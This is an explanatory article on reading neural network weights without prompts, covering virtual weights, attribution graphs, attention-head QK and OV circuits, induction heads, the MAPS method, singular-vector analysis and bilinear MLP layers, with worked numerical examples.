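# Prompt-independent weight analysis of neural networks

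## What it means to read weights without a prompt

A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding numbers. It computes some of these numbers, called activations, from the input, so they change from one input to the next. Training sets the rest, called weights or parameters, and they then stay the same for every sentence or image the network processes.

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out from a network's weights how it gets from input to output. Most explanation methods, inside this branch and outside it, start with a single input. A saliency map highlights the regions of an image that most influenced its classification. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes LIME as a method that perturbs a single input and fits a simple linear model around that decision. Even a good explanation of this kind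 may not show what the network will do with another input.

A network's weights stay the same whatever prompt, or input text, a user gives it. A description drawn from the weights could therefore be prompt-independent, meaning true of the network for any prompt, and so could support claims about inputs nobody has tried. This would be useful because, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), people go on discovering capabilities in large models, some of them harmful, years after training. The forum post *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT 2* reports a small success with this approach on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its author used the weights, without running the model, to predict which first-layer neurons would respond to contexts such as Spanish text or emotive language, then tested the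 predictions on passages with and without the property and reported that the results supported them.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and writes to. A layer reads by multiplying the vector by a weight matrix and writes by adding a result to the vector. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into logits, which are scores for each possible next token.

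The layers are of two kinds, attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions. For each token, a head computes an attention pattern, which sets how much to draw on that token and each earlier one. It then adds a mix of information from those positions, weighted by the pattern, to the current position. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, then multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the residual stream. The nonlinear function's outputs are the activations of the layer's neurons. A common choice of function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

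Many neurons stand for more than one thing. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. So researchers often look for features instead. A feature is a direction in the space of activations (a particular weighted combination of neurons), or a unit learned for the purpose, that responds to a recognisable property of the input.

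A network can represent more features than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that when each feature was rarely active, small networks learned to store more features than they had dimensions, with some interference between overlapping directions. This is called superposition. It would be useful in a transformer, because far more neurons read from and write to the residual stream than the stream has dimensions. One MLP layer alone typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1, and just as many neurons have yet to read from it.

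A common way to recover features is to train a transcoder, a wide layer that approximates an MLP layer's output with only a few units active at a time. Each unit serves as a feature, with one vector that sets what it reads from the residual stream and another that sets what it writes.

### A virtual weight, worked through

No single matrix connects two features in different layers, so they have no weight between them in the ordinary sense. But layers only add to the residual stream, so a later feature can read what an earlier one wrote unless something in between cancels it. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this gives any two layers an implicit direct connection, which is the product of the earlier layer's output weights and the later layer's input weights. They called these products virtual weights. For a pair of features, the virtual weight is the inner product of the source's writing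 vector and the target's reading vector.

Take a residual stream with two dimensions. The source feature writes (2, 1) and the target feature reads (1, −1). The virtual weight is

$$V = 2 \times 1 + 1 \times (-1) = 1.$$

On a prompt where the source has activation 3, it adds (6, 3) to the residual stream. The target reads 6 − 3 = 3, which is the source's contribution to it. On a prompt where the source has activation 0, it contributes 0, although the virtual weight is 1 on both prompts.

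The 1 is the virtual weight, which doesn't depend on the prompt. The 3 and the 0 are local attributions, the amounts that one component contributed to another on a particular prompt. Here, each is the weight times the source's activation. A virtual weight is how much the source pushes the target up per unit of activation, if the source is active. The source may never be active when the target matters, so a large virtual weight can connect two features that never occur together in real text. Such a weight is one example of an interference weight, a by-product of superposition that is useless or harmful to the model.

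Neither number determines whether the target fires. If the first source contributes 3 and a second contributes −5 on the same prompt, the target's total input is −2, so a ReLU target does not fire.

### Attribution graphs

Real transformers complicate this arithmetic in two places. Before a layer reads from the residual stream, the model usually normalises the vector, dividing it by a number that depends on all the vector's entries. If that number is 2, the contribution of 3 shrinks to 1.5, but the divisor changes with the prompt. Attention is the bigger problem. Suppose the source is active on an earlier token, and a head carries its output to the target's position through matrices that swap the two coordinates, so that (2, 1) arrives as (1, 2). The target reads 1 − 2 = −1, which is still a fixed product of weights. But the head also scales what it moves by the attention pattern, which the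 weights on this path do not determine. With an activation of 3, the contribution is −1.5 if the attention is 0.5, and zero if the attention is zero.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) deals with both problems by running the model on one prompt and freezing its attention patterns and normalisation divisors at the values recorded there. It also replaces the MLP layers with transcoder features (a cross-layer version, in which a feature can write to several later layers) and adds an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the original layers' output. The only operation left between one feature and the next is multiplication by constants, so the contributions to a feature add up exactly to its input.

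The result is an attribution graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the features active on the prompt, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. Each edge is the source node's activation times a weight, which is the sum over every linear path from source to target, including paths through frozen attention heads. Only the part of the weight from paths that stay in the residual stream is the same on every prompt. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune nodes with little influence on the output. Their default setting keeps about a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

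One of their examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their small 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths to the output, which run from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote the first letter of each word. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it contributes by steering attention, which the graph cannot include. Because its attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the heads attended where they did.

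The graph may also describe only the stand-in and not the original model. The error terms force their outputs to match on the prompt in question, but two systems can reach the same output by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues call agreement in the steps mechanistic faithfulness, and they test it by intervening. When they ablated (switched off) features in the original model, the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graphs predicted. This is decent evidence for individual links. The evidence for longer chains is weaker, because the discrepancies between the stand-in and the original were modest one layer after a disturbance but grew considerably over later layers.

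Even so, an attribution graph is much easier to read than a full table of virtual weights. As the toy example shows, multiplying by the activation removes every connection whose source feature is inactive, and nearly all features are inactive on any one prompt. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding interference weights was their group's main motive for studying attribution graphs. The drawback is that each graph covers only one prompt.

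### How much data a reading uses

Analyses called weight reading vary considerably in how much input data they use, so their claims about untried inputs also vary in strength.

A weights-only analysis uses no data. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), for example, factors the weights of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, with a standard matrix decomposition and interprets the factors without a dataset. The forum post *Positional kernels of attention heads* does not fully meet this condition because it runs a single text through the model to fix some attention quantities. It then uses only the weights to score 3,072 first-layer neurons and keeps the hundred or so that pass a threshold. *Circuit Insights* (2025) interprets transcoder features from their weights without a dataset, but the transcoder first had to be trained on the model's activations. "Weights-only" therefore describes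 the interpretation step better than the whole procedure.

Other analyses combine weights with dataset statistics. They usually multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often, or how strongly, its two features are active together over a large body of text. The weight of 1 in the example above would stay important if the source and target features often fire on the same token, and would drop to zero if they never do. This filters out a lot of interference. The resulting description is still prompt-independent, since it doesn't concern any single prompt, but it depends on the dataset. A connection that matters only on some rare kind of text will get a low score, even though covering rare kinds of text is a large part of the reason for a global reading.

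A learned decomposition goes further and changes the objects under study. A training procedure uses data to decide how to split the network's weights into parts, which the researcher then reads. Like the original weights, these parts belong to the network as a whole, but a different dataset could have produced different parts.

### Giving the rows and columns a meaning

All of this is needed because a weight matrix on its own is close to meaningless, although every weight is available for inspection. In the residual stream, even the individual numbers are arbitrary. Rotating the two-dimensional example by a quarter turn makes the source write (−1, 2) and the target read (1, 1). Both vectors change, but the virtual weight is still −1 + 2 = 1. A model with all its matrices rotated to match would behave identically. But the virtual weight is useful only to someone who knows what the source and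 the target respond to.

Researchers first worked seriously on this problem in vision models, in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that Olah and colleagues began in the online journal Distill in March 2020. Their introductory essay still has about the clearest example of a readable weight. InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to curves in a particular orientation, and they take input from simpler curve neurons in an earlier layer. The connection between an early curve neuron and a later one of the same orientation is a 5×5 grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. The positive weights lie along a curve, so the later neuron responds when small pieces of curve are arranged along a larger one. The researchers tested this understanding by setting all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the trained ones. They also said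 that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021), a later article in the thread, describes the method behind such readings. It compares a network to a compiled computer program, with the weights as the machine instructions, and notes that researchers had rarely examined weights beyond the first layer. First-layer weights are easy to interpret as a picture because their inputs are the red, green and blue values of the image. Deeper in the network, the inputs are hundreds of other neurons. The researchers therefore label each neuron with a feature visualisation, an image optimised to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. These images serve the same purpose as variable names for someone reverse-engineering a program. For one car-detecting neuron, the researchers treated the weights at each spatial position as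 a direction and visualised it, which gave a grid of pictures with car windows above and wheels below. Such a grid would be misleading for a neuron with several unrelated meanings, because one image per position cannot show them all.

Many of the interesting connections in InceptionV1 pass through an intermediate layer. To study them, Voss and colleagues multiply the weight matrices along the path and either ignore the nonlinear steps or replace each with its closest linear approximation. They call the products expanded weights. Virtual weights apply the same idea to the residual stream. In one case, expanding the weights made a neuron easier to understand. Its inputs were many detectors of black-and-white against colour, and tracing the weights back one more layer showed that it responds to an absence of colour in the centre.

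In another case, multiplying the weights together hid the mechanism altogether. InceptionV1 detects some object boundaries by a change between fine and smooth texture, in either direction. In a simplified version, a fine-texture neuron excites one detector with weight +1 and inhibits its mirror image with weight −1, and a boundary neuron adds the two detectors' outputs. Multiplying the weights along each path and adding the results gives 1 − 1 = 0, so texture appears irrelevant to the boundary neuron. This calculation omits the ReLU, which in the actual network sets the inhibited detector to zero before the addition, so the two effects don't cancel and the boundary neuron responds.

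The remaining problem is the number of weights. The Distill researchers mostly looked at the largest ones and admitted they did not know how much the many small ones mattered. They also tried compressing the weights into a few components, which explained much of the variation but could merge things that should be separate, such as the two directions of texture change. They generally started from neurons they already considered interesting. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) makes this its main criticism of the whole tradition, arguing that the method works well when one knows in advance which behaviour to look for but has never produced an account of everything a model contains.

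## Attention heads read from their weight matrices

InceptionV1 has no attention heads, so the Distill methods did not apply directly to transformers. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues found a way to read a head from its weights, mostly by rewriting its arithmetic in a more convenient form.

### Four matrices, two products

A head has four weight matrices. The query matrix $W_Q$ turns the residual stream vector at the current position, $x_i$, into a query, $W_Q x_i$. The key matrix $W_K$ turns the vector $x_j$ at each position $j$ up to the current one into a key, $W_K x_j$. The dot product of a query and a key is an attention score. For each query, the softmax function converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and these form the attention pattern $A_{ij}$. The value matrix $W_V$ extracts a vector from each $x_j$, the head averages these vectors, weighted by $A_{ij}$, and the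 output matrix $W_O$ maps the average back into the residual stream.

Queries, keys and values are short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers. Substituting their definitions makes them disappear (leaving out a constant scaling factor):

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_j, \qquad h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\, x_j.$$

An attention head's four weight matrices affect the model only through two products. The QK circuit, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, determines what information it moves from those positions.

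The four matrices have no fixed meaning individually. Doubling every entry of $W_K$ and halving every entry of $W_Q$ doubles every key and halves every query, so every score stays the same. More generally, for any invertible matrix $R$, replacing $W_K$ by $RW_K$ and $W_Q$ by $(R^{-1})^\top W_Q$ leaves the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ unchanged, because $R^{-1}$ and $R$ cancel. The entries of a key matrix therefore reflect an arbitrary choice of coordinates, and only the product is a property of the model.

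### Tables of tokens

The two products still use the coordinates of the residual stream, which are arbitrary too. Elhage and colleagues get rid of these by multiplying on both sides by matrices whose rows or columns stand for tokens, namely the embedding matrix $W_E$, which supplies the starting vectors, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which produces the logits. This gives two tables for each head:

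$$W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_U W_{OV} W_E.$$

Each entry in the QK table is the attention score from a current token to another token. Each entry in the OV table is how much attending to one token raises the logit of another as the next token.

Apart from normalisation and position, these tables describe nearly everything in a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP layers. The logits are the sum of one term per head and a direct term, $W_U W_E$, which depends only on the current token and captures pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama". Each head's term relates an earlier token, the current token and a possible next token. Elhage and colleagues call such a triple a skip-trigram, and found many by searching the tables for large entries. One of their models, for example, raises the probability of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset", when the current token is "K" and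 "Israel" appears earlier in the text.

The tables also explained some odd errors. A head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its QK table links "keep" to "in" and "at", its OV table links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", and neither table holds all three tokens. Such errors were common in the weights. They can be derived from the two tables without finding a prompt that triggers them.

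But the tables are huge, with 2.5 billion entries each for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Entries in the QK table are also hard to compare across current tokens, because softmax normalizes the scores for each query separately. A score of 5 may be high for one current token and ordinary for another. And a zero in one head's table may only mean that another head already performs that function.

### Detecting copying

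The most common behaviour in these one-layer models was copying, where attending to a token makes that token more likely. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to detect copying without going through the billions of entries in the OV table. An eigenvector of the OV table $M$ is a weighted combination of tokens $v$ for which $Mv = \lambda v$, and the number $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. If $\lambda$ is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination. For example, the combination might contrast plural words with singular ones, so that attending to plurals makes other plurals more likely.

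A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. In a one-layer model with 12 heads, 10 had eigenvalues clearly skewed towards positive values, and inspecting the tables by hand gave the same result. The calculation takes little compute because moving the last factors of a product to the front doesn't change its nonzero eigenvalues. They can therefore be computed from $W_V W_E W_U W_O$, which has only as many rows as a value vector has entries, instead of $W_U W_O W_V W_E$, which has 50,000 rows.

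Positive eigenvalues are good evidence of copying but not proof. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the table

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, but attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1. The eigenvalues of any matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, here 3, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average.

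### Two heads that make an induction head

With two attention layers, heads can build on one another. A second-layer head may read what a first-layer head wrote, and it can do so through its queries, its keys or its values. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. They measure each by multiplying the two heads' matrices, as with any virtual weight, and checking how large the product is. For K-composition the measure is

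$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} \rVert\, \lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert},$$

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. They then subtract the value that random matrices of the same shape would give.

In the two-layer model the researchers studied, the only clear composition was K-composition between one first-layer head and a few second-layer heads. The first-layer head mainly attends to the previous token. The second-layer heads are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. A software bug caused an error in the published diagram of the composition scores, and the researchers later added a corrected one, so the exact scores matter less than the tests that followed.

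Suppose a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again. At "Sally", the previous-token head has copied information about "Aunt" into the residual stream. At the second "Aunt", the induction head's query matches the key at "Sally" because both contain information about "Aunt". The head therefore attends to "Sally", and its OV circuit raises the logit of "Sally".

Under this account, the OV table should copy tokens and the key-side path through both heads, $W_E^\top W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} W_E$, should match each token with itself, so both matrices should have mostly positive eigenvalues. They did for every induction head, and these heads were at the extreme end of the model's heads on both measures. The researchers had picked these heads for their strong K-composition, but that did not guarantee positive eigenvalues, because a large product can just as easily have negative ones.

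The heads also attended to the right places when the model was run on random tokens repeated three times, a kind of text that would never have appeared in its training data. Learned statistics about which words go together could not easily explain this.

### What the frozen graph leaves out

The same mechanism matters in much larger models, but attribution graphs that freeze attention explain only part of it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An attribution graph with frozen attention has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally". The edge is correct, but it shows little more than that the word appeared before. The graph doesn't explain why heads attended to that token rather than another.

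Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, went back to the QK circuit to answer it. They trained sparse autoencoders, which are wide layers that rebuild the residual stream from a few active features at a time. If the current position is a sum of features $v_a$ with activations $f_a$, and the earlier position a sum of features $v_b$ with activations $g_b$, then the attention score is

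$$s = \sum_{a,b} f_a\, g_b\, \left(v_a^\top W_{QK}\, v_b\right) + \text{terms for biases and errors}.$$

Each term belongs to one query-side feature and one key-side feature. The researchers list the largest terms and call them QK attributions. The part in brackets is the same on every prompt, but the activations vary, so a QK attribution is still local.

One group of heads marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt. Their scores came mostly from pairing "first name" features on the query side with "title before a name" features (for words like "Aunt" or "Mr.") on the key side. A later group carried "Sally" to the second "Aunt". The large terms for these heads suggested that they attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. This resembles the induction head of the two-layer model, but here the match depends partly on meaning, not only on token identity.

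To test the explanation, the researchers reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only inside the QK circuits of the relevant heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. The behaviour is spread over many heads. The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads to get this effect, partly because later heads compensated for earlier ones.

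When Kamath and colleagues asked the same model whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two matched, and another set did so if they clashed. They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare. Swapping a "yellow" feature for a "red" one in the heads' queries flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads behaved the same way on sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. The raw weights gave some support for this mechanism without any features or prompts, since the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ tended to be positive for the heads that detect a match and negative for those that detect a clash.

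QK attributions explain individual scores, but attention depends on how the scores at different positions compare. A head may attend to "Sally" because the score there is high or because something lowered the scores at other positions. The method produces negative terms for those other positions, but someone has to inspect them by hand.

One can also drop the activations and read the bracketed weights alone. The forum post *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* does this for a layer halfway through Gemma 2, an open model from Google, using about 16,000 published autoencoder features in place of tokens. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) also writes a head's computation as a weighted sum over pairs of features. Each term works as a rule that makes a given output feature more or less likely if one feature appears earlier and another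 appears at the current position. These rules are skip-trigrams over features instead of tokens. Their quality depends on the quality of the features, which take data to train.

### Scoring heads for known relations

Token tables avoid that drawback. The largest attempt to use them across whole models is MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS), which Elhelo and Geva (2024) introduced in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* to find which heads perform a given operation without running the model. They compute the OV table of every head and test it against a list of token pairs, such as France and Paris for the relation "country to capital". A head's score is the fraction of pairs for which the second token is among the $k$ highest entries in the first token's part of the table. For most relations $k$ was 10, or 25 for models with a larger vocabulary. A head counts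 as implementing a relation if its score reaches 15%, a threshold the researchers chose partly by comparison with randomly initialised heads.

The study covered 20 relations, from copying and first letters to antonyms and English-to-French translation, in six models: GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, two sizes of Pythia and two sizes of Llama 3.1, the largest with 70 billion parameters. To test whether the scores computed from the weights matched the heads' behavior, the researchers ran the models on short prompts such as "This is a document about England" and scored which tokens each head promoted. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the correlation between the two scores was 0.85 for country to capital and 0.95 for copying names. It was much weaker for some relations, such as 0.46 for linking products to companies.

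A correlation between a head's score and its outputs doesn't show that the model relies on that head. Elhelo and Geva therefore switched off the highest-scoring heads for a relation, up to 150 of them in most models, and measured accuracy on questions that need the relation. For comparison, they switched off the same number of random heads, and they also measured accuracy on unrelated control tasks. Some results for Pythia 12B follow.

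| Relation | Accuracy, intact model | Relation heads off | Random heads off | Control tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |
| Word to first letter | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.91, 0.74 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.88 |

The result for capitals is about as clear as such experiments can give. The result for comparatives is harder to interpret because performance on the control tasks also fell. The drops were often smaller in the Llama models, but they still exceeded both baselines for 9 of 11 relations. These results are strong evidence that the tables identify heads that matter for a relation. They are weaker evidence that each head does what its table suggests, because removing a hundred heads at once doesn't show what each one does.

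Earlier prompt-based studies of a single task had identified heads in GPT-2 small that copy names or suppress them. MAPS recovered all of these and found 25 more heads in that model that perform similar operations. Elhelo and Geva suggest that the extra heads may be active in tasks nobody had examined.

Scoring heads against a list finds only what is on the list, a weakness critics also see in the Distill work. So Elhelo and Geva added a second procedure that starts from the head. It picks the 30 tokens whose embeddings the OV matrix stretches the most relative to their original length, looks up the five strongest outputs for each, and asks GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to describe any pattern. GPT-4o described one for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. For example, one head maps time periods to longer ones, such as day to month and month to year. In 80% of the cases they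 checked, human judges agreed with GPT-4o on whether there was a pattern, which is decent, but GPT-4o could still have invented a fair number of the patterns.

### Singular vectors as candidate features

Token tables can only describe operations on single tokens. A different approach takes the directions from the head's own matrix. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

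$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top,$$

where the $u_k$ are unit vectors at right angles to each other, the $v_k$ are too, and the singular values $\sigma_k$ set the strength of each piece. The attention score between a current vector $r$ and an earlier vector $s$ becomes $\sum_k \sigma_k (u_k \cdot r)(v_k \cdot s)$. Each term is large only if $r$ has a component along $u_k$ and $s$ has one along the matching $v_k$. A head whose keys have 64 dimensions has at most 64 such pairs, which is a far shorter list than 2.5 billion table entries.

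*Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) used these pairs to trace parts of GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification, a standard test. The model has to complete sentences such as "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to" with the other name. The traces were more detailed than earlier accounts of the circuit and identified features that heads use to pass information to each other.

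It isn't obvious that singular vectors should match a model's features, because singular vectors are always orthogonal, while features in superposition overlap. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied when the two match. They trained a toy model with more features than dimensions and one attention head, which was meant to attend when the current token contained one feature of a chosen pair and an earlier token contained the other. With 20 features in 10 dimensions and one pair, the trained head had a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along the two features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs, all 40 paired features aligned with singular vectors. The features the head used had also become orthogonal to the rest, which reduces interference.

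Their main theorem covers the case of a single pair. After training, the query-side singular vector points along $\Sigma^{-1}x$, where $x$ is the feature the head should detect and $\Sigma$ is the sum of $ww^\top$ over all the features $w$ that can appear in the current token. If the features spread evenly in all directions, $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the singular vector points exactly along $x$. If they don't, it tilts. Suppose there are just two features, $x = (1, 0)$ and $y = (1, 1)$. Then

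$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}x = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular vector, (1, −1), is 45 degrees away from the feature. This direction suits the head because it responds to $x$ and gives exactly zero for $y$, but a researcher who took it for the feature itself would be wrong. The error may be tolerable in practice. When Franco and colleagues made the toy features about as uneven as autoencoder features in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75 (1 would be perfect alignment). The results are cleanest when a head needs no more features than it has dimensions, because beyond that some features have to share dimensions.

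The evidence in real models is indirect because nobody knows their true features. If alignment holds, a few singular pairs should account for most of a head's attention to a token. In Pythia-160M, one to four pairs were typically enough for the heads involved in indirect object identification. This concentration developed during training and vanished when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors while keeping the singular values, so it isn't just a consequence of a few large singular values. Some heads did not show it strongly, and all of this evidence comes from one task in two small models.

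In the Pythia results, the pairs that contributed most were often among those with the smallest singular values. Someone analyzing weights without data would naturally look first at the pairs with the largest singular values, and could therefore miss the ones the model uses.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, found the same thing in GPT-2 small. They gave every singular direction in the heads and MLP layers an adjustable multiplier, then trained the multipliers on task data to keep as few directions as possible without changing the model's predictions. For indirect object identification, about 9% of the directions were enough to give the same answer as the full model 77% of the time. Keeping the directions with the largest singular values instead did considerably worse. On a number-comparison task, the answers matched only 33% of the time, so the method doesn't always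 preserve behaviour.

Ahmad and colleagues found directions with different functions within one well-known head, the sixth in layer 9. One direction separates names from actions, giving positive values to "Mary" and negative ones to "gave". Another responds to named people, usually more strongly at their first mention, and a third picks out the first token of the text. Earlier work had called this head a "name mover", but a single label like that doesn't capture this variety. The researchers acknowledge that they assumed but did not prove that singular directions correspond to real subroutines.

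Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, tried to label the directions automatically. They took the top three singular vectors of every head in Llama 3.2-1B and had a language model explain each from the text that activates it. For head 25 of layer 11, the language model described the second query vector as words about festivals and the matching key vector as months, holidays and seasonal events. This head attends from "pumpkin" back to "Halloween", and setting the corresponding singular value to zero weakened that attention.

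The intervention is stronger evidence than the labels because, as Cho and colleagues point out, automatic explanation also produces plausible descriptions for random directions. A good explanation score therefore does not show that a direction means anything. Many of their singular vectors scored zero. They took only the top three, so they may have missed the small but heavily used directions that Franco and colleagues saw in Pythia. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* uses a contrastive method, rather than the singular vectors of the weights, to split the space of queries and keys into a few low-dimensional parts.

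### Where a head's matrices mislead

Token tables are exact only when a head reads token embeddings directly and writes directly to the logits, but in a deep model other layers come before and after. MAPS found relations mostly in the middle and upper layers, and GPT-4o described a pattern for only 20 to 60% of heads in the early and last layers, compared with 60 to 96% in between. Early heads probably still do useful work. Elhelo and Geva suggest they may compute general-purpose features that later layers use and that have no counterpart in the output vocabulary. Finding no pattern in an early head's token table is therefore very weak evidence about what the head does.

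An OV table also doesn't show when the head is in use. Its entry for France and Paris may be large, but the head moves nothing from "France" on a prompt where it attends elsewhere. Induction heads, for example, attend to the first token and contribute nothing when there is no earlier match. MAPS leaves out the QK circuit. Some of its scores also had weaker correlations once a head could draw on the rest of the prompt. For the relation between a word and its last letter, the correlation in the 8-billion-parameter Llama fell from 0.67 to 0.36.

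Including the QK circuit helps, but many current models encode position by rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on its token's position. The rotation sits between $W_Q^\top$ and $W_K$, so the QK product in these models changes with the distance between tokens.

A more basic objection applies to any study of parts in isolation. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on bounded Dyck grammars, which generate strings of correctly matched brackets with limited nesting. To predict which closing bracket may come next, a model must know which bracket is still open. The obvious algorithm attends to the last unmatched bracket, so a researcher might look for a head that does this.

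When a model predicts the next bracket in a balanced sequence, removing a matched pair such as "()" from the text never changes what may follow. Wen and colleagues proved that, for a class of two-layer transformers, solving this task amounts to meeting a balance condition, under which the contributions of matched brackets cancel out. Very different weights satisfy this condition, including some that produce nearly random attention patterns and still make the right predictions. Ordinary training also reached widely differing solutions, even when the researchers restricted the architecture heavily. So a head in a working model may show no trace of the expected algorithm, and the role of a head that seems to show it may depend on how the other layers use its output. This problem affects the induction-head analysis less, because that analysis multiplied the matrices of two heads together and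 then tested the pair on new text. MAPS analyzes each head's table separately and relies on ablation experiments to connect the tables to the model's behavior.

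## Bilinear layers and proofs about small models

Attention heads are easier to interpret from weights than MLP layers, because a head applies only linear operations to the information it moves. MLP layers apply nonlinear ones, and the exact token tables of Elhage and colleagues covered only models without MLP layers.

### How one nonlinear step gets in the way

A neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) has a weight of 1 on x₁. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1 if x₂ is 1, but leaves it at 0 if x₂ is 0. A neuron in a language model has hundreds or thousands of inputs, and any of them can push it over or under the threshold. The effect of one input therefore depends on all the others, and even a table with an entry for every pair of inputs can't describe it fully.

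*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) compares stacks of layers with and without nonlinear steps. Without the nonlinear steps, $k$ matrices of size $m \times m$ multiply into a single $m \times m$ matrix, so $m^2$ numbers describe the whole stack at any depth. With a ReLU between the matrices, all $km^2$ weights matter, and the complexity grows exponentially with depth.

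One way around the problem is to approximate the layer with a transcoder. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) instead replaces the layer with one whose weights are easier to analyse.

### From two matrices to eigenvectors

Many current language models use a gated MLP, which multiplies the input by two matrices, $W$ and $V$, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to one of the results, and multiplies the two results together entry by entry. A bilinear layer does the same without $\sigma$. The activation of its neuron $a$ is

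$$g_a(x) = (w_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ai}\, v_{aj}\, x_i x_j,$$

where $w_a$ and $v_a$ are the neuron's rows in the two matrices. The numbers $b_{aij} = w_{ai} v_{aj}$ form a third-order tensor, an array with three indices instead of a matrix's two. Inputs still affect each other in this layer, but only in pairs, and the strength of each pair is a fixed number.

A third matrix, $P$, maps the neurons to the layer's output. Suppose a researcher wants to know what drives the output in some direction $u$, for example the direction that raises the logit of the digit 5. Adding up the neurons' contributions to that direction gives one matrix:

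$$u \cdot P g(x) = x^\top Q\, x, \qquad Q = \sum_a (P^\top u)_a\, w_a v_a^\top.$$

Since $x_i x_j$ equals $x_j x_i$, only the sum of $Q_{ij}$ and $Q_{ji}$ affects the output, and replacing both entries by their average changes nothing. The result is the symmetric interaction matrix for $u$. Symmetric matrices have real eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ and eigenvectors $e_k$ at right angles to each other, so the output becomes a sum of squares:

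$$x^\top Q\, x = \sum_k \lambda_k (e_k \cdot x)^2.$$

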